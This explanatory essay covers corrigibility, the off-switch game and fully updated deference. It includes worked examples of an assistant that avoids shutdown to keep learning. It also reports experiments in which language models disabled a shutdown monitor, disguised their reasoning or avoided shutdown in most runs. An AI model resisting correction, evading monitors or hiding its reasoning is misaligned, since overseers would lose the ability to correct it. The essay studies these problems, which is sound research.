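Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person's answers stay the same, but the pair also collects the 3 points for legacy code on version 1.0, so it earns (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal strategy. The assistant doesn't ask about legacy code because running it on the wrong system does little harm, while a person who can't see the code would refuse it too often.

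Giving the person more information seems an obvious remedy, but it can reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the best assistant always asks, and the pair earns 1 on average. If the person sees the full version number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, so they can refuse it on version 1.0 and accept it otherwise. The pair earns 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant still asked every time.

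Garber and colleagues prove that better information can't lower the payoff of the best joint strategy, even when it lowers deference. They also show that making the assistant less informed, or letting it send a limited number of messages first, can reduce deference. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, because it can then always leave the decision to them. This is a good reason to build systems that explain what they have found, though few people could absorb everything a coding agent has read.

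The person earns more when the assistant acts alone, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about. A designer who doubts the payoffs might reasonably accept 1 instead of 7/4 to get an assistant that always asks.

The person may also be worse off when the robot doesn't ask. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) imagines a warehouse robot about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. A safe retrieval is worth 430 and an unsafe one −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot expects that asking wouldn't change her decision,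 so it retrieves the item without asking, and the stack probably falls.

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, because the operator can then treat the question as a warning. The robot is only 50% sure that she has the values in the example, but asking whenever it sees a damaged bracket still gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 points on average. Over repeated rounds, an operator can also learn from accidents or earlier questions that she should look more closely. Tong doesn't let the robot abandon the retrieval on its own, an option most designers would add. This option would prevent this accident, but not those where the robot sees the damage and needs the operator to judge how much it matters.

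### When a learning robot does better than an obedient one

Even when orders are free and well informed, a robot still has to decide whether to follow them to the letter. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of the person's reward and takes the action with the highest average reward under its posterior. They prove that the learning robot does at least as well on average if its prior and its model of the person are correct. It does strictly better unless the two robots always act alike, which happens only if the person never errs.

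Suppose a family values pasta at 1 and fish at 0, and its orders follow the noisy-choice model with T = 1. It orders pasta on 73% of evenings and fish on 27%. An obedient assistant earns an average of 0.73 per evening. One that has learned the family's reward ignores the orders for fish, serves pasta every evening and earns 1. Milli and colleagues show that a more erratic person eventually gains more from such an assistant, but that the gain takes longer because each order contains less information.

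Now suppose the family never errs. It orders fish on the 27% of evenings when the grandparents visit, because fish is then worth 1 and pasta 0. The assistant has no feature for who is at the table, so it receives the same mix of orders as before, draws the same conclusion and serves pasta every evening. It earns an average of 0.73 per evening, while the obedient assistant earns 1. Disobedience now loses 0.27 per evening, as much as it gained in the first case, and the assistant can't tell from the counts of orders which case it is in.

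In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten actions and ten features, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than an obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than one with the correct set, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Designers should therefore prefer too many features to too few, at least if the robot will have enough data to learn which ones matter.

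The method of estimation also affects obedience. A robot that acts on the single reward that makes the orders most probable will follow a person's first order whenever some reward in its hypothesis space could justify it. A robot that uses the full posterior may not, because its prior can outweigh one order. The first robot also behaves the same if its designer has misjudged T, since a wrong T rescales the estimated rewards without changing their ranking. These results are compatible with the finding of Benavoli and colleagues that a robot must represent its uncertainty, because here the robot receives the order before it moves, without giving up any reward, and so never has to decide whether to wait for an answer.

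Milli and colleagues use this early obedience to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to do the same thing. If it often would have acted differently, its features probably can't explain what the person wants, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others after the first ten rounds.

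The test would not catch the mistake about the grandparents, because a single order for fish also fits a family that prefers fish. Carey describes a more dangerous case that the test would also miss, in which a robot registers a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore every instruction to shut down, while its records would show that it had always obeyed.

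### Redirecting a robot with one action

A robot can also be hard to correct because its prior outweighs anything the person could do in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* demonstrates this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each have one left to place. One possible goal needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

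Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, and the robot assumes that they act as if they were building alone. Placing a block at the side is the only sensible move under that goal, but one of two equally good moves under the other. If the robot's prior for the person's true goal is b, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

For b = 1/4, this is only 0.4, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which is also wrong. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person has no move that leads to the shape they want. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes one who never errs.

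A robot that expects the person to teach can avoid this. It reasons that a person who knows how the simpler robot responds would place a block at the side only if they had the first goal, and on top only if they had the second. One block is then enough for the robot to identify the goal, as long as its prior gives both goals some chance. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal strategy for the whole game if each goal has its own signalling actions and using them carries no penalty for the person. Computing this strategy then takes little more work than planning with a known goal.

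The proof assumes perfectly rational players and a fixed list of goals, and it covers steering the robot between those goals, not switching it off. The person's incentive to signal can also become tiny, shrinking exponentially if b is below 1/3 and the simpler robot in this reasoning almost always takes its best action. Even slight noise in the person's choices can then obscure the signal.

The robot's assumption that the person is teaching also has to be correct. If someone wants one block at the side and one on top but isn't thinking about the robot, they will start at the side about half the time. The teaching-aware robot will then add a second block at the side and build the wrong shape, whereas the simpler robot with b = 1/4 would have built the right one. The paper's answer is that a responsive robot at least gives the person an action that achieves each goal, but the person has to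 know which goal the robot will infer from each action.

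## When the system has learned all it can

Under the off-switch theorem, a system has a reason to defer to people only while they know something about the reward that it doesn't, and every successful update weakens that reason. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable system may lose the reason long before it finishes learning, because it can foresee that it will learn. The argument is central to a dispute between the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the developers of assistance games. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange between them.

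### A sixth option

In Arbital's example, a system considers three candidate reward functions equally likely, and no outcome is close to optimal under all three. The system believes that people know which one is correct and would pursue it fairly well on their own.

Suppose a dinner assistant has 100 evenings ahead, and the candidate rewards are "quick", "cheap" and "home-cooked". A dinner designed for the correct reward scores 10, one for another reward scores 0, and a compromise between two rewards scores 5 under each. The dinners the family would arrange without the assistant score 7. The assistant starts serving quick dinners, and the family reaches for the off switch. The assistant infers that "quick" is wrong, which leaves "cheap" and "home-cooked" at 50% each.

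| Option | Expected score over 100 evenings |
|---|---|
| Keep serving quick dinners | 0 |
| Serve cheap dinners | 500 |
| Serve home-cooked dinners | 500 |
| Compromise between cheap and home-cooked | 500 |
| Switch off and leave dinner to the family | 700 |

The assistant therefore accepts shutdown, although it could arrange better dinners than the family could if it knew the correct reward. With more candidate rewards, shutdown usually looks even better, because a compromise between many different rewards scores poorly on each.

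Arbital then adds a sixth option, which is to avoid shutdown, watch people until the correct reward is clear, and then act on it. If ten evenings of watching are enough, and the family arranges its own dinners in the meantime, the assistant expects 10 × 7 + 90 × 10 = 970 points. It will avoid being switched off unless avoiding it would lose more than 270 points.

If one of the three candidates is correct, the family benefits too. But suppose the family cares about eating together, which the assistant can't consider, and the dinners it makes itself are again worth 7. The assistant settles on "home-cooked" and serves each person an elaborate meal at a different hour. A dinner like this is worth only 2 to the family, which ends up with 70 + 180 = 250 points instead of 700, while the assistant still calculates 970.

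### The argument in steps

The general argument has six premises:

1. An uncertain system gathers evidence for as long as the evidence is worth more than it costs.
2. The system averages over any uncertainty that it can't resolve, so it acts as if the average reward were the true one.
3. Once it has gathered all the evidence worth having, the system therefore behaves as if it had one fixed reward, T.
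4. For any prior that people currently know how to write down, T is probably far from what they want.
5. A system with such a reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its reward.
6. A sufficiently capable system can predict all this in advance, so it has the same reason now.

If the premises hold, uncertainty makes a capable system no easier to correct than one that had the fixed reward T from the start.

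Arbital lists exceptions to premise 5. For example, the system may have a limited task that leaves most of the world alone, or it may expect to lose more by fighting than the disagreement is worth. Premise 6 also needs care. Arbital concludes that the system would behave as if it had already updated, but the dinner assistant doesn't yet know which dinners it will later prefer, so it can't serve them. It can only predict that it will want to be running, whichever reward it settles on, and that is enough to give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

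A designer probably can't keep the assistant deferring by making its uncertainty impossible to resolve. The assistant defers only if it believes that the family's behaviour suits the correct reward, and then watching the family reveals the reward. If that behaviour is ambiguous because it suits both remaining rewards fairly well, the assistant can probably find dinners that suit both even better. And if the behaviour has nothing to do with the correct reward, the assistant has no reason to leave dinner to the family.

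Arbital suggests that the system would instead need to believe that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after accounting for every sign of error, including people reaching for the switch. The page compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but it isn't clear that any of them yields reasoning a designer could use.

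### Replies about the prior

One reply is that the argument only combines two familiar problems. The first is a bad prior. Russell objects that the system could become certain of a terrible reward only if its designer gave every other reward zero probability. If the prior includes the true reward and the system reasons well, it avoids shutdown only when people really would be better off with it running.

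The second problem is that keeping a system's probabilities accurate takes resources, and developers may favour systems that act effectively over systems with accurate probabilities. If so, a capable system could be wrong about whether shutdown is harmful, but such errors would also threaten most other approaches to alignment.

This reply is right about where the damage comes from, but the repair is harder than it suggests. A designer can describe a prior that includes everything, for example by giving some probability to every possible computer program, but must also specify how likely each reward makes each piece of human behaviour. A mistake there can mislead the system, as with the vegetarian family and the visiting uncle. Yudkowsky adds that a system stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of the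 rewards that remain.

The two also disagree about learned rewards that are almost right. Russell argues that if maximising the learned reward gives people 99.9% of what the true reward would have given them, they would still be much better off than without help. This is right, but his 99.9% describes how good the outcome is. A learned reward can agree with the true one in 99.9% of ordinary situations and still lead to a terrible outcome, because a strong optimiser may look for its best option among the other 0.1%. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that people can currently state to fail this badly.

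Russell also applies the off-switch game to the sixth option. The system can announce its plan to keep observing and let people refuse. If it isn't sure they will agree, perhaps because observing uses scarce resources, it has a reason to ask. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it. In the dinner example, however, the harm comes after the ten evenings of watching. The assistant believes that both the watching and what follows will be good for the family, so a refusal looks to it like a mistake.

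### Replies about the limit

A more modest defence is that a learning rule doesn't have to work with unlimited evidence and intelligence. The study of human minds may keep pace with AI, so that the best available model of people is always good enough for the systems then in use. This is plausible if the approach only has to work for a limited period, or if AI does much of the research on human minds. Uncertainty would then help, because a system that still lacks basic facts about what people want has good reason to ask. But the defence fails if AI advances faster than the study of human minds, and a developer may not notice this in time.

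Others accept that deference will end and see nothing wrong with that. A system that has correctly learned what people want would treat their instructions as evidence, and they would have no reason to correct it. Astral Codex Ten calls such a system a *sovereign*, in contrast to a corrigible one. Making it defer forever would require it to ignore what it has learned.

People may be unable to tell a system that has learned the right reward from one that has learned a wrong one, because both will be confident and both may predict everyday behaviour well. Yudkowsky argues that a learning rule good enough to produce a safe sovereign would solve a different problem from corrigibility, and that if its designers left out one line of code, the resulting system wouldn't let them add it.

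Uncertainty therefore doesn't avoid the hardest part of learning what people want. Even if an assistant knew what a family would do in every situation, it would still need to work out which of those choices were mistakes, and it couldn't do that from more observations of the same kind. A designer who has solved this problem may not need the system to defer, and otherwise uncertainty makes it defer only until it has learned what it can. Russell compares learning a reward to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the answer, and Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. So the approach helps with learning values, but much less with correcting a system that has learned them wrongly.

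A system might also learn that people want to be able to switch it off. If every reward function the assistant in the dinner example still considers possible subtracts 300 points for overriding the family, avoiding shutdown is no longer worthwhile, and further learning needn't change this. But with 1,000 evenings ahead, the assistant would gain 2,970 points by staying on, and the same penalty would be far too small to deter it.

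### Whether drift keeps the system deferring

Drift seems to weaken premise 3, because a person who keeps changing always has new information. A system that expects change will never finish learning what the person wants now.

But it can often get the new information without leaving itself open to correction. Suppose the family's wishes switch between "cheap" and "home-cooked", and the assistant can usually tell which applies by watching what they take out of the fridge. If it is right on 95% of evenings, it earns an average of 9.5 per evening, well above the 7 from switching off. Switching off would be better only if its guesses were right less than 70% of the time. It could also ask "cheap or home-cooked tonight?" and follow the answer, while ignoring any instruction to switch off.

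Drift gives the assistant a more lasting reason to defer when it can't learn what the family wants just by watching. For example, the family may not know whether they want fish tonight until somebody suggests it, so the assistant has to propose the dinner and wait for their reaction. This protects the family's control over individual dinners, but the gain from asking may be small, as it was for the filter, and occasional wrong answers can cancel it. Drift gives the assistant even less reason to accept permanent shutdown, which would end its chance to serve all the later dinners.

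A system can also become certain of how people's wishes change while remaining unsure of what they want today. If the assistant is sure that the family's wishes move only between "cheap" and "home-cooked", each new dinner can shift its estimate between those two but never towards "eating together". It keeps learning, but treats any attempt to change its learning rule as a mistake. Arbital similarly argues that a system would by default protect its prior just as it would protect a fixed reward.

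*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives examples of change that perhaps no fixed set of hypotheses would anticipate. A developer might train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. Later, users form a close relationship with the assistant and approve things they would otherwise have refused, so explicit approval no longer coincides with free choice. Spizzirri argues that a description of human values becomes dangerous when the process it governs can no longer revise it. Continual learning avoids this danger only if people can also revise the hypotheses and the learning rule.

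Drift also gives the assistant an incentive to make the family more predictable, unless its designer prevents this. The assistant receives a reward of 9.5 per evening when the family's wishes keep switching and would receive 10 if they stayed the same.

### Making acceptance part of the goal

Designers can try to make a system accept correction regardless of how much it still has to learn. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that shows why this is difficult. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

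One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it interfered with the button. Designers can drop this assumption, or make the agent's preferences depend on what people ask. Thorstad's example is a dog that drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would rather eat it.

*Scoring actions as if the agent refused correction.* Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. The agent gets an option to refuse updates at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing people from sending them. The designer then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

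new reward = expected future score under the old goal if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and looks no further ahead, although the expected score already includes long-term effects.

In Hudson's example, an agent walks to a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off that route disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and the detour takes six. On the direct route, there is a 50% chance of a shutdown request after two steps, and δ is 0.1.

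| Action | Score under the old goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2 | 6.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 4 | 4 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 4 | 4.1 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. A large reward for shutting down would have encouraged it to trigger the shutdown request on purpose.

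Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through approved channels, and that the agent performs as well as before until somebody requests one. No other corrigible goal does better by the standard of the old goal. The proofs assume that the old goal doesn't reward the agent for keeping it. The performance results also assume that the effects of an action don't depend on the goal behind it. Blocking updates must have some downside for the agent, or it will be indifferent between blocking and allowing them. An extension covers new agents that the system creates, but the designer needs to know which actions would create incorrigible ones.

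The transformation works even for a system that is certain of a wrong reward, so it avoids the problem of fully updated deference. However, the system doesn't ask for corrections, and it can do serious damage before anyone sends one. It also seems to share a weakness with Holtman's car factory. It scores actions as if it will refuse every update, so it has no reason to prepare for the goal an update may give it.

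Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. With the transformed goal, they still cheated about 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation changes only how a system responds to correction. The test shows that these models can follow a description of the goal, but it does not show that training would instil it.

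*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five separate objectives: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation.

For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible action loses at least half a point on reversibility. Acting without approval changes the first objective from +1 to −1, which loses 20 points. Acting gains nothing on the switch objective, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. The most the assistant could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so waiting scores higher.

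Nayebi proves that in a single round the best assistant always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues the task. The result doesn't require a rational person or any uncertainty about the reward, and it follows fairly directly from rewarding the assistant for waiting. But the assistant would also wait for a toddler's permission to keep driving. In the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues, it would always ask, and the person and assistant would get less reward than they could unless the person could learn from the assistant's messages which kind of code it had.

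A second theorem limits the chance of a violation over many rounds when the system has learned the objectives imperfectly. Its conditions are much stricter than they look, because they can hold only if a reward in the next round counts for less than one ninth of the same reward now. With the weights above, it must count for less than 1%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that plans even a few steps ahead. The theorem also guarantees that people benefit overall, but only if the worst safe round is at least as good for the task as the best possible round, which is almost never the case.

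Nayebi describes the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, namely finding accurate measures of truthfulness, reversibility and the other objectives. That is still difficult, given how often language models have learned to exploit flaws in reward models.

*Making preferences conditional and incomplete.* Benavoli and colleagues prove a version of Thornley's result for any system whose preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about its task. To avoid this result, they make the shutdown preference depend on the person's instruction and rank obedience above the task. Unlike the 300-point penalty, this ranking doesn't weaken as the number of evenings grows.

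Benavoli and colleagues show that such a ranking can meet the requirements of the shutdown problem in principle, but they acknowledge that the ranking is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. Absolute priority also causes problems when nothing is certain. A dinner assistant that might mishear an instruction would prefer even a tiny reduction in that risk to any number of good dinners, so it might keep checking its microphone instead of helping with dinner.

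The incompleteness in their proposal lets a system represent two options as incomparable. Thornley uses incomparability differently, proposing an agent that compares two futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both. The agent then has no reason to give anything up to stay on. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

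Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that the evidence for the problem should be stronger before developers accept that loss. In the most thorough test that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues told 13 language models that continuing a series of maths problems would trigger their shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When told to allow shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 avoided it in 2% of runs or less, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to account for much of the resistance in this test. But the models date from 2025 and little was at stake in the test, so the results are weak evidence about more capable systems with long-running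 goals. The loss in performance also varies between proposals. Hudson's transformation causes almost none before an update, while Nayebi's assistant loses some with every question.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which asks them not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop, retrain or shut them down, and explains why. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent a correction. Claude no longer has this duty to the people giving it orders if somebody has stolen the model or bypassed Anthropic's official processes.

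The main reason is that people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough to trust its judgement. Askell and Carlsmith compare four cases. If a model has good values, accepting correction should lose little. If it has bad values, accepting correction could prevent a disaster. A model that resists correction may turn out well if its values are good, but its developers would have been lucky. If its values are bad, the result could be catastrophic.

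Suppose there is a 1% chance that the values are bad, in which case accepting correction prevents a loss of 1,000. If the values are good, accepting correction loses 1. The average benefit is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the average loss is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

This argument still applies once the model has learned what people want, because Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to accept oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. But a model with bad values might calculate the benefits differently, or not care about them. Askell and Carlsmith therefore ask Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, so that its safety doesn't depend on whether it accepts their argument.

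In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give safety a very high but not absolute priority when weighing it against other values. The exceptions are a few hard constraints, which are absolute and include never clearly and substantially undermining Anthropic's legitimate oversight. Anthropic admits that it might come to regret restricting a model that was in fact trustworthy, and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Unlike the three formal proposals, the constitution has no proof, but Anthropic already uses it to train deployed models.

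People disagree about whether Claude's constitution asks for too little obedience. *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* warns that if Claude feels obliged to refuse some corrections, it may become less obedient in general. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer to train models just to follow orders, because a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should subvert human control for the greater good. Askell and Carlsmith answer that a fully obedient AI would be only as safe as the people in charge of it.

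### If there is no true reward

Uncertainty about the true reward makes sense only if a true reward exists. Astral Codex Ten doubts that it does, because people want different things at different times, don't always know what they want, and may want something under one description but reject it under another. Spizzirri makes a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no reward function can represent a person's values completely, because a reward function ranks every pair of outcomes.

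An assistant that considers only complete reward functions can be unsure which one a person has, but not whether the person has one at all. If a parent can't rank an evening of cooking with the children against an evening of rest, the assistant may still eventually estimate an exact exchange rate between the two. Its confidence in that rate would show only how well the rate predicts the parent's choices.

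Benavoli and colleagues propose that a system can keep several objectives and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri replies that the system must still act. It can weight the objectives, which brings back the common measure, or it can choose arbitrarily. It can also ask a person every time, but that isn't practical for a system that makes many decisions.

This objection matters less for everyday decisions. People routinely trade off time, cost and taste, and a rough reward function may be good enough for choosing dinner. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. The objection is more serious for a system that moderates online speech, where free expression can conflict with users' safety, or for one that acts with little supervision.

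It also suggests a reason to defer to the parent that remains however much the assistant learns. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is valuable because it reveals a fact about the reward. If the parent has no ranking between cooking and rest, there is no such fact to reveal, and the parent settles the question by deciding. An assistant that had observed the family for years might predict the decision, but the parent would still not have made it. An assistant that maximises an inferred reward gives no weight to whether the parent has actually decided, so its designer would have to build in respect for the parent's right to decide.
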